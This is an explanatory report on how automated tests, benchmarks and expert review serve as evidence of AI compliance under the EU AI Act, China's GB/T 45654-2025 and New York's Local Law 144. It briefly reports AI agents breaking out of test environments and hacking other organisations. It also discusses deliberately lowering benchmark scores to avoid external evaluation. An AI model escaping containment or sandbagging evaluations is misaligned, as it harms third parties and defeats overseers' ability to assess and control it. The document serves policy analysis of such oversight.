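# Automated testing and expert review as evidence that AI models comply with regulation

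## What has to be shown, and the two kinds of evidence

Developers increasingly have to show public authorities that their AI models meet legal requirements, and they can offer two main kinds of evidence. An automated test is a fixed procedure that puts inputs to a model and scores the outputs without a person judging each one. In an expert review, people with relevant technical or subject knowledge examine a model, its outputs or its documentation and reach a reasoned judgement. Automated tests are cheap to run, and anyone with the same model and script can repeat them. Expert review takes longer, and two reviewers may disagree. The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires such evidence for the most advanced models.

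### Models and systems

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. In its FAQ on the law, the European Commission quotes the preamble, which says that models are essential components of systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". A model becomes a system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. For example, a language model that one company rents out to programmers is a model, while the travel assistant that a second company builds on it, with a chat window and permission to charge a card, is a system. An AI agent, which takes actions as well as answering, will usually count as a system containing a general-purpose model, meaning one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different products.

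This distinction determines who has to prove what. The company that develops a model, called its provider, is responsible for it. High-risk systems, such as AI used in law enforcement or medical devices, fall under separate rules with separate dates.

The distinction between models and systems also complicates the evidence, because people mostly use systems, and a model with a web browser and hours of computing time can do things that the same model in a plain chat window cannot. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook of July 2025 for providers of general-purpose models, compromises on this point. Its safety chapter, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to models, but signatories accept that an assessment should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture, the software around the model and the computing resources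 available when it runs. An assessment that tests only the bare model is therefore incomplete.

### The duty in Article 55

Article 55 of the Act binds providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the law, defines systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market, through either the models' reach or harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples including chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Act as adopted presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.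 The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that these duties would apply to 5 to 15 providers, but warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

Those providers must:

- evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make it fail;
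- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
- track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The first two duties lead to most of the testing. Neither sets a pass mark, whereas China's standard for generative AI services does. Article 55 also does not specify who must do the testing. Under *Recital 114*, part of the Act's preamble, testing may be internal or independent and external, and it matters most before a model first goes on the market.

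The burden of showing compliance lies with the provider, which has three routes. It can rely on an approved code of practice. It can follow a harmonised standard, a European technical standard written at the Commission's request, once one exists. Or it can demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. (To fine a company, the Commission still has to find an infringement.)

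Safety, compliance and demonstrated compliance are different things. A model is safe if it does not lead to serious harm. Its provider complies if it has done what the law requires, which under Article 55 is largely a matter of conduct (evaluating, mitigating and reporting). The provider demonstrates compliance if it can give the Commission evidence that holds up under examination. A provider that never tests its model breaches Article 55 even if the model is harmless. A provider can also test carefully, mitigate every risk it finds, and still release a model that somebody uses for an attack nobody foresaw. And a provider can do all the required work but keep records too poor to prove any of it. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission can fine a provider for false, incomplete or misleading answers to an information request, as well as for breaking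 the underlying rules.

### The standing of the Code, and enforcement so far

On 1 August 2025 the Commission issued an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Article 55 and of Article 53, which covers all general-purpose models. The Code remains non-binding, and a signatory can withdraw at any time, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. For companies that sign and adhere to the Code, the Commission will concentrate on monitoring that adherence, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies that don't sign have to explain their own measures, for instance through a gap analysis that compares those measures with the Code's, so the Code is a benchmark for them too. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models.

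The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Signing carries less legal weight than complying with a harmonised standard, which creates a legal presumption that the provider meets the duties the standard covers. Article 55 states only that providers "may rely on" the Code.

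Article 55 has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Acting through its AI Office, it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures and, in extreme cases, have a model withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a legal news site.

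The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies. Cornelißen says that more than 30 providers received requests and that most of them were not already in informal contact with the Office.

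The hardest case so far began in summer 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. As of 6 December, the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

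Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the breaches happened during testing. But Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development, and Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Act does cover such incidents, providers will need evidence from well before a model's release.

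The rules for high-risk systems take effect later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Under the European Commission's current timeline, those rules start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as employment and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The explainer *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the rules were delayed because neither the harmonised standards nor the bodies that will assess such systems were ready. The delay does not affect Article 55.

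### The methods, applied to one model

Suppose a provider must show, before releasing a general-purpose model, that the model will not give attackers serious help in breaking into computer networks. The provider could use any of the following evidence, in which the numbers are invented.

| Method | What it is | Applied to this model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test | A fixed procedure that puts inputs to a model and scores the outputs without a person judging each one | A script sends 1,000 requests for attack code and counts the replies that contain a refusal phrase |
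| Benchmark | A published set of test items with a scoring rule, for comparing models | The model attempts 40 published hacking exercises, each with a secret string to find; the score is the share it solves |
| Judge model | An AI model that grades another model's outputs | A second model reads the 1,000 replies and grades how useful each would be to an attacker |
| Red teaming | A search by people or programs for inputs that make a model fail | Testers spend two weeks on disguised requests, role-play and long conversations, trying to get working ransomware |
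| Uplift study | An experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without a model's help | Sixty students try to break into a practice network, half of them with the model and half with only a search engine |
| Expert review | Examination by people with relevant knowledge, who reach a reasoned judgement | Two experienced security testers read the logs and the provider's account of likely attackers, then write an opinion on whether the model changes what a real attacker can do |

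Some of these methods fall between the two kinds of evidence. A judge model's output looks like an opinion, but no person weighs each reply, so the test is still automated. Red teaming by a program is also automated, but skilled people's red teaming is closer to expert review, especially if they also explain how serious their findings are. An uplift study needs human participants and usually experts to design the task, but its main result is a measured difference between two groups.

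The methods can also disagree about the same output. For example, a reply might open with an apology and a refusal but then supply the attack code anyway. The script that counts refusal phrases would score it as safe, while the judge model, if it works, would score it as dangerous. A security tester might call it harmless because the code exploits a flaw that has been patched in every current system.

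The Code's Measure 3.2 lists most of these methods as examples, along with simulations and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. It also requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. A fixed list of questions is unlikely to find such behaviour on its own, because someone had to think of every question beforehand.

### How the Code divides the work

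Running every method at every stage would be slow and very expensive, and Measure 1.2 of the Code splits the work. Throughout a model's life, signatories carry out "lighter-touch" evaluations at set trigger points. The Future of Life Institute's text gives automated evaluations as the example. These evaluations need not meet Appendix 3, the Code's stricter requirements for model evaluation. The provider chooses the trigger points and has to justify them in its written safety framework. They can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access, how much compute the model uses when it runs, or the model's affordances (roughly, the tools and permissions it has).

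The provider in the example might run the 40 hacking exercises overnight each time the training compute doubles. A jump in the score from 10 to 45 percent would prove little about attacks on real networks, but it would be a good reason to investigate further. Under Measure 1.2, signatories broaden or deepen the assessment, or start a full one, depending on the results of light tests, monitoring after release and serious incidents.

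A full assessment has four steps. The provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each of them, and determines whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The provider must do this at least before the model goes on the market, and again if the reasons for calling the risks acceptable no longer hold or if the model's use changes substantially. The evaluations in the second step must follow Appendix 3, including parts 3.4 and 3.5, which cover who does the evaluating. Providers may reuse earlier work that still fits.

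Automated tests and expert review can both be used during development and in the full assessment before launch. Benchmarks are among the methods listed for the full assessment, and a provider can bring in experts early. The two stages differ in how reliable a result has to be. A quick test with little quality control is good enough to raise an alarm but not to justify a release. It can also give a false negative. If the overnight test misses a new ability, the provider may not find out until the next full assessment.

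The provider reports the results to the AI Office in a Model Report, which justifies in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable and sets out the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The provider also sets the criteria for "acceptable". Three civil society groups objected in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The EU already has some capacity. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, and the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing one Anthropic and one OpenAI model in September 2026, according to Cornelißen.

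Such a justification contains very different kinds of claims. The provider of the example model might claim that the model solves few of the hacking exercises, that its refusals hold under pressure, that a novice does little better with it than without it, that the tests covered the attacks that matter, and that the remaining risk is acceptable. A script can settle the first claim, but the last requires a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, which a test score can't provide. The claims in between make up most of a real compliance file, and it is harder to tell which parts of them automated testing can support and which parts expert review can support.

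## Turning a legal duty into a test with a pass mark

Turning a legal duty into a test with a pass mark takes five steps: interpret the legal text, state a measurable property, choose test items, choose a metric for scoring the answers, and set the pass mark, which is the lowest score that counts as meeting the requirement. Each step involves choices that lawmakers did not make. For example, a script can count how many hacking exercises a model solves, but someone first has to decide that hacking exercises are the right thing to count. The resulting test usually leaves out part of the duty.

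### Non-discrimination, step by step

Non-discrimination is a good duty to try turning into a test, because the idea is familiar and researchers have built many benchmarks for it. The fullest public attempt is COMPL-AI, a free framework that ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released in October 2024 (INSAIT, 2024). *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov et al., 2024) derives a set of tests from the text of the AI Act and applies them to twelve language models.

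Guldimann and colleagues started from a sentence in Recital 27 of the Act's preamble. Under it, those who develop and use AI should involve a wide range of people, promote equal access, gender equality and cultural diversity, and avoid "discriminatory impacts and unfair biases that are prohibited by Union or national law". The researchers used only the quoted part and treated its two terms separately. They took "unfair biases" to be about how a model represents groups, for example whether it associates some of them with crime, and "discriminatory impacts" to be about how it treats individuals in an actual application, such as an assistant for judges at sentencing.

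This step left out the involvement of different people, equal access, and the reference to what is prohibited. EU discrimination law covers only certain grounds and areas of life, and it allows some practices that disadvantage a group if there is a good enough reason. A benchmark records a difference between groups whether or not a court would find it unlawful.

The interpretation also changed the kind of duty. Recital 27 isn't binding. The Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep documentation that covers its methods for detecting identifiable biases, "where applicable". That duty concerns what the provider does and writes down. Guldimann and colleagues argued that the spirit of the law implies at least monitoring bias during development, so they tested the model's outputs. Their argument is reasonable, but a provider could meet or breach the documentation duty whatever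 its model scored on their tests.

Some rules are easier to interpret. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, turned the Act's rules on prohibited and high-risk systems into flowcharts of yes-or-no questions. They based these on their own reading of the law to avoid relying on a model's interpretation. This works for rules that depend on whether a system does a particular thing, but the word "unfair" is much harder to break down into yes-or-no questions.

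The second step is to state a measurable property. For discriminatory impacts, COMPL-AI uses two. A model's estimate of a person's income should not depend on the person's sex, and its recommendations should not depend on the recipient's protected characteristics. Both are sensible but narrow, since a model could satisfy them and still rank CVs unfairly. The framework also tests the model on its own, whereas most of the discrimination that a court would recognise happens in a system, such as a hiring tool with its own instructions and data and a manager who reads the output.

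The next step is choosing test items, and for bias COMPL-AI uses three existing benchmarks. In one of them, BBQ, the model reads about a situation and is asked about something the text leaves open. An item in this style might say that a 25-year-old and a 78-year-old were trying to book a taxi on a phone, and ask which of them found the app difficult. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks the older person has relied on a stereotype. BBQ's writers generated its more than 58,000 questions from templates and drew on stereotypes in English-speaking American society, so a high score is weak evidence that a model is free of prejudices particular to Poland or Portugal, where the Act applies.

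The same answers can pass or fail depending on the metric. Suppose a model classifies 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women as having a high income. The gap is 15 percentage points, which gives a score of 0.85 on a scale where 1 means no gap. The ratio between the groups is 45/60, or 0.75. With a pass mark of 0.80, the model passes on the first metric and fails on the second.

Equal rates may also be the wrong target. Suppose that in the real data, 30 percent of the men and 11 percent of the women earn above the line. A model that judges everyone correctly will show a gap of 19 points, so a model with no gap must be wrong about some people. Recital 27 gives no guidance on which of these models is fair.

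Guldimann and colleagues put every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1 and took simple averages, because the Act doesn't rank its requirements. This averaging can hide large differences between models. Among the nine open models, for which they could run all the bias benchmarks, Qwen1.5-72B had the best bias score, 0.84, but its fairness score of 0.37 was the worst of all twelve models. Llama 2-70B had the second-worst bias score, 0.68, and the best fairness score, 0.63. Their averages are close, at 0.60 and 0.65. A company looking for the less discriminatory of the two would choose Qwen on bias and Llama on fairness, though both requirements come from the same sentence in the Act's preamble.

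COMPL-AI has no pass mark. Guldimann and colleagues write that they can't turn their scores into conclusions about compliance until official standards exist. People who have to approve a model for use can't wait for those standards, so somebody picks a pass mark. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard at the bank BNP Paribas that runs COMPL-AI's tests on a model and sorts the scores into bands, with boundaries at 0.40 and 0.70. The paper acknowledges that these boundaries are policy choices and don't come from the Act.

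Applied to the 2024 scores, those boundaries put ten of the twelve models in the top band for bias. For fairness, they put no models in the top band, eleven in the middle band and Qwen1.5-72B in the bottom one. Lowering the upper boundary to 0.60 would let two models pass on fairness without any change to the models or the law.

The dashboard also has a gauge that combines four weighted requirements into one figure: resistance to cyberattacks (35 percent), toxicity (25), privacy (20) and robustness (20). Bias and fairness have no weight by default, so a manager who looked only at the gauge would learn nothing about discrimination. The bank can change the weights, and the individual scores appear further down the page.

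### How much of the law the benchmarks cover

Non-discrimination is one of the better-covered duties. COMPL-AI divides six groups of principles into eighteen technical requirements and, by Quériaux and colleagues' count, links twelve of them to benchmarks. (The principle of human oversight yields no technical requirement, because it concerns how people deploy a system.) Of the other six requirements, explainability and corrigibility (roughly, how easily people can correct or reverse what a system does) have no agreed tests. For energy use and the general description of the model, the provider fills in a form, and the last two requirements summarize other results. The BNP Paribas dashboard sends explainability and corrigibility to named human reviewers, so in practice expert review covers requirements that the benchmarks don't.

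Overall scores for the twelve models, which date from 2024 or earlier, ran from 0.72 to 0.84. All of the models did well on harmful content, scoring at least 0.96, but badly on fairness. The smaller and older ones were much less robust to changes in a question, such as spelling errors and paraphrases. General ability did not reliably predict the other scores. Qwen1.5-72B did well on the capability tests but came last on both fairness and estimating how likely its own answers were to be right.

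Some of the scores are more informative about the tests than about the models. All twelve models got a perfect 1 for protecting personal data, because the available benchmark could not detect memorised personal data in any of them. An auditor who took that score at face value would conclude that every model had solved the problem, but the benchmark has little ability to detect it. Copyright scores were also nearly perfect, but that test only checks for passages from certain popular books. Every model got 0 for traceability, since none came with a built-in watermark.

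Guldimann and colleagues also concluded that none of the models complied with the Act, mainly because the developers disclosed too little about their training data and methods, which has little to do with benchmarks. They add that COMPL-AI "is not an official auditing software" and that nobody should read its results as legally binding.

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, counted how many questions in benchmarks already in use bear on each of the risky capabilities and propensities (behavioural tendencies, such as making things up) in the EU's Code of Practice. They started from the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, excluded tests of pure coding or mathematical skill, and chose six benchmarks with 194,955 questions. More than half came from MMLU, a large set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and most of the rest from BBQ. They added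 one newer benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, to see whether recent expert-written questions did any better.

A judge model then assigned the questions to the Code's categories. To check the assignments, human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, with at least 30 from each benchmark.

On average, 61.6 percent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, and 31.2 percent concerned unreliable performance. Several categories had no questions, including the ability to evade human oversight, self-replicate and develop AI autonomously. These capabilities matter most for loss of control, one of the four risks that every signatory of the Code has to assess.

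The zeros partly reflect which tests the study counted. Question-and-answer benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting self-replication, since a model would have to act to demonstrate it. The six also leave out SecureBio, a biosecurity test that appears in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation. The study shows that a provider can't cover the Code's risks by reporting the usual public benchmarks, but it doesn't show that nobody tests for these capabilities.

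Vanschoren (2025) reached a similar view in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre. The study gives Vanschoren's own opinion, not an official Commission position. It distinguishes benchmarks of general capability, which are fairly mature, from safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful behaviour and are still developing. One survey lists 144 safety benchmarks, but many are very narrow, and many contain model-written questions, which can be unreliable. Maturity also varies a lot by risk. Cybersecurity has a well-developed set of tests, and several groups are working on tests for chemical and biological weapons risks. Evaluation of harmful manipulation and loss of control is at an early stage.

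The study also notes that the Code puts more emphasis on security and misuse than traditional AI safety research does, and less on content problems such as bias. The available benchmarks therefore don't match the Code's priorities very well. A provider will find tens of thousands of questions about stereotypes but hardly anything on whether its model would evade oversight.

Vanschoren concludes that a simple numerical score can't fully describe a model's risk, and recommends testing in tiers. All general-purpose models would first go through cheap capability tests, along with some checks for manipulation and loss of control. Those above a threshold, or meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would then get more demanding tests for specific risks. A group of experts from several fields would set the threshold, which is still a pass mark but mainly determines which models are tested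 further.

### China's fixed pass marks

China has gone much further in setting numerical standards for safety. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China and usually known by its number, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation in 2026. The "/T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory, but it is meant to support the filing and registration of generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, so its numbers matter to any company that has to file.

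The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", from inciting subversion of the state to pornography and false information;
- nine kinds of discrimination: by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation and health, plus a residual category;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets;
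- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breach of privacy;
- two risks for sensitive services such as medical information, namely content that is badly inaccurate and content that is no help to the user.

The provider has to build its own test material. Its main bank must have at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. It also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and another of at least 500 that the model should answer even though they touch on sensitive subjects such as ethnicity, history or gender. The provider must update all three banks at least once a month. For the automated checks, it keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates weekly, and classifiers (models that sort content into categories) that cover all 31 risks.

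The assessment then combines people and software:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Who or what grades it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the main question bank | 1,000 questions | People | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers to the main question bank | 1,000 questions | Keywords and classifiers | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | People | At least 95% refused |
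| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | People | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, for each type such as text or images | 4,000 items | People | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, for each type such as text or images | 10% of the data | Keywords and classifiers | 98% acceptable |

A service has to meet every mark. If human graders find 93 percent of the answers acceptable and the software finds 88 percent, the model fails. Requiring both makes sense because human graders and software make different mistakes. A keyword list will catch a slur in every one of a million documents but miss a polite paragraph arguing that women make poor engineers, which a human reader would notice.

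The two refusal tests also work well as a pair. A model that refused every question would pass the main test, because a refusal contains no prohibited content, and it would score 100 percent on the questions it should refuse. But it would fail badly on the questions it should answer. Without that last test, the easiest way to comply would be to refuse everything, which would make the service useless.

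The 90 percent rule for the model's answers is in the main text, in clause 5.2. The marks for refusals and the sample sizes for testing outputs are less firm, because they appear only in an appendix of reference methods. Clause 5.2 requires the model to refuse all questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others. The appendix requires it to refuse at least 95 percent of the first kind and at most 5 percent of the second. Such thresholds are probably the only practical way to test the rule, but they let a model break the clause as written in one case out of twenty and still count as compliant. The standard doesn't explain why the pass mark is 90 percent for the model's answers and 96 or 98 percent for its training data.

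The standard names nine kinds of discrimination, which is more specific than Recital 27, but it pools all 31 risks into one rate. A bank of exactly 2,000 questions might include only the minimum of 50 on gender discrimination, and a random sample of 1,000 would then contain about 25 of them. A model that gave a sexist answer to all 25 would still score 97.5 percent if its other answers were acceptable. It could fail every question on four of the nine kinds of discrimination and still reach about 90 percent. The refusal test might not catch the problem either, since a sample of 300 could include as few as a dozen questions about gender, and a model can get 15 wrong and still pass. A separate pass mark for each risk would fix this, though the provider would need many more questions for each one.

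The standard also sets how many questions a provider needs, but each provider writes its own. Two companies that both report 92 percent have therefore answered different questions, and the company that wrote easier ones has an advantage. CSET writes in its introduction to the translation that it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given the fierce competition and quick turnover of models in China.

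### A benchmark score in place of an outside evaluation

The EU's Code of Practice has no equivalent of the 90 percent rule, but it does let benchmark scores decide something important. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model as well as testing it themselves. One of the exceptions is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, which the Code calls the safe reference model. Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions, and the provider applies them separately to each systemic risk:

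1. The provider doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. On state-of-the-art, lightweight benchmarks of both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could materially raise the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think it has risen.

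For the second and third conditions, the provider must build in a wide enough safety margin to allow for measurement error and missing information.

The provider from the earlier example has a current model that solves 18 of the 40 hacking exercises. It now wants to release a smaller, cheaper model that solves 15 and also scores lower on general tests. If the other two conditions hold, the provider can skip the external evaluation for cyber risk. If the new model solved 26, the provider would need that evaluation.

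The pass mark is, in effect, another model's score. Unlike a fixed percentage, it doesn't require anyone to know how many exercises a model must solve to be dangerous, only that the old model was acceptable and the new one is no more capable. It also spares providers an expensive procedure for small updates. The weakness is in how reference models qualify. A model released before the Code came out can serve as a reference if the provider knows it well enough and there are no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The Code does not require it to have been evaluated externally, so a new model can go without external evaluation because it resembles an old model that also went without one.

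Gradual drift is also a risk, because a new model that goes through the full assessment can itself become a reference, and each comparison allows minor increases. The third condition and the safety margin should limit this, but both depend on the provider's judgement. As a partial safeguard, if a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped.

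The second condition also depends on the quality of the benchmarks available for the risk in question. There are many for cyber offence, but for loss of control, Prandi and colleagues found empty categories and Vanschoren found an early-stage field. Two models could therefore get similar loss-of-control scores because the tests don't measure how they differ.

### New York City's computed ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 also relies on a number but sets no pass mark. It covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *AEDT FAQ*. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates. The department's *Notice of Adoption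 of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires the audit to calculate the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic category.

The auditor then divides each category's selection rate by that of the most selected category. If a tool selects 50 percent of the men who apply and 40 percent of the women, the "impact ratio" for women is 40/50, or 0.80. JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date* explains that the auditor must also do this for combinations, such as Hispanic women, and may leave out categories that make up less than 2 percent of the data. The law sets no minimum ratio, because the number is meant to inform applicants and the public. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.40 has met its duty to audit, although it may still be violating ordinary discrimination law.

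The ratio has advantages over COMPL-AI's fairness score because it concerns an actual decision about jobs and is easy to understand. But the law has been poorly enforced. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but state auditors found 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

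Much of the difficulty was finding out who used such tools. The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), mentions that the city struggled to spot violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit. Employers can also stay outside the law by having human managers play the predominant role in the decision, as Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* points out. The city has since promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. These problems don't depend on how the ratio is defined, so a regulator that relies on a number still needs people to check that companies calculate it when they should.

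### The case for and against a number

The best argument for a numerical pass mark is predictability. A company in China can run the tests a month before it files and get a rough idea of whether it will pass. A provider in the EU has to argue that its systemic risks are "acceptable" under criteria it wrote itself, and finds out later whether the AI Office agrees. A fixed mark also limits arbitrary decisions, because an official who dislikes a company can find fault with a long safety argument much more easily than with a passing score.

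A pass mark treats providers equally only if they all take the same test. GB/T 45654-2025 applies one pass mark to questions that each provider writes itself, and the Code compares each new model with a reference that its provider chose. A common test run by a regulator would be fairer, but the regulator would have to write it, keep it secret and replace it regularly.

Low cost is another reason to use numerical tests, although the advantage is smaller when people do the grading. Human checks under the Chinese standard cover at least 1,600 model answers, or about 53 hours of work at two minutes each. This is still cheap for a large company, and the software checks cost almost nothing once the keyword library and classifiers exist.

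The main objection is that developers will train their models specifically to pass the test. Prandi and colleagues note that OpenAI included data from two mathematics benchmarks when it trained GPT-4, which makes the model's scores on them hard to interpret. A legal pass mark makes this more tempting. Among other safety measures, the Chinese standard recommends building a bank of risky questions, using it to optimise the model and then testing the model again. This is a good way to make a model safer, but the standard doesn't require the training questions to differ from those in the official assessment. If they overlap, the score partly measures memorisation. The monthly updates help somewhat. The EU's Code, by contrast, lists keeping test data out of training as one mark of a sound evaluation. AI Luminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, keeps some of its questions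 private for the same reason, as Vanschoren describes.

Appendix 2.2 creates the opposite incentive. A provider benefits from a low score, since a model that appears less capable escapes outside evaluation. The provider could lower the score without cheating, by putting less effort into getting the best performance out of the new model than it had put into the old one. Strict rules about how to run the benchmarks therefore matter a great deal, but they are hard to enforce from outside.

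The other objection is false precision. A model that scores 90.2 percent can pass while one that scores 89.8 percent fails, although sampling error could easily account for the difference. Decimals can also make a score based on little evidence look reliable. A reviewer at BNP Paribas once asked what was behind a model's score of 0.50 for disclosing that it is an AI. Somebody had to search a 209-line log to find that the score was based on ten responses.

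A pass mark can work even if its exact value is arbitrary. A speed limit of 50 km/h is no better founded than one of 48, but it works because speed is closely connected to danger and the police can measure it directly. The case for a pass mark is therefore strongest where the measured property is close to the legal duty. Telling people that they are talking to an AI is a fairly good candidate. COMPL-AI tests this with 74 scenarios, some of them deliberately misleading, and counts how often the model denies being human. However, the duty in Article 50 of the Act applies to the system rather than the model, so a clear label in the chat window might satisfy it whatever the model outputs. For non-discrimination, the measured property is much further from the legal duty, and a fixed mark on a benchmark would mostly measure how well a model does on that benchmark.

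Pass marks also go out of date as models improve and test questions leak. Vanschoren suggests that authorities review benchmarks and thresholds every six months and let better methods replace them. That would keep the marks meaningful but remove some of the predictability that makes them attractive, since a provider that starts training a model in January may not know which mark it must reach by release.

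## How much an automated result proves

A score from an automated test supports a claim about one version of a model, run under stated settings, on inputs like those in the test. Suppose the provider in the earlier example reports that its model refused 98 percent of requests for attack code. The full claim is that this version, with this system prompt and this amount of reasoning before each answer, refused 98 percent of 1,000 English requests from a particular list, as scored by a particular judge model. The number may change if any of those details change. A regulator usually wants to know something broader, such as whether the model will help attackers once millions of people can use it.

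A model's name may not identify the model being tested. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models for their benchmark *Humanity's First Exam* but left out Gemini 3.5 Flash because requests for it had begun going to Gemini 3.6 Flash. An auditor who used the old name would have tested the new model without noticing. Companies that host a model can also run it with a shorter context or at lower numerical precision, which may affect its capabilities. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore advises evaluators to record the model version, the host, the version of the test code and every setting, and to keep full logs of what the model and any judge model wrote.

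### The official guidance and its scope

The network links government bodies from nine countries and the EU. It completed this guide, its first, in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide builds on AI 800-2, a more detailed document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). AI 800-2 came out as a first public draft in January 2026 and was open for comment until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST's list of updates still showed no final version on 6 December, so AI 800-2 remains a voluntary draft.

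The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It identifies two sources of random variation: a model may answer the same question differently each time, and the evaluator could have picked different questions. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft also encourages evaluators to release transcripts and qualify their claims.

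Both documents are mostly about what a model can do. The network's guide excludes red teaming (including automated refusal tests), tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. These exclusions include much of what a compliance file needs. A provider can use the guide's methods to measure a refusal rate, but it can't cite the guide as official advice on refusal testing. The network also warns that evaluators who decide to automate tend to end up testing whatever a machine can score easily.

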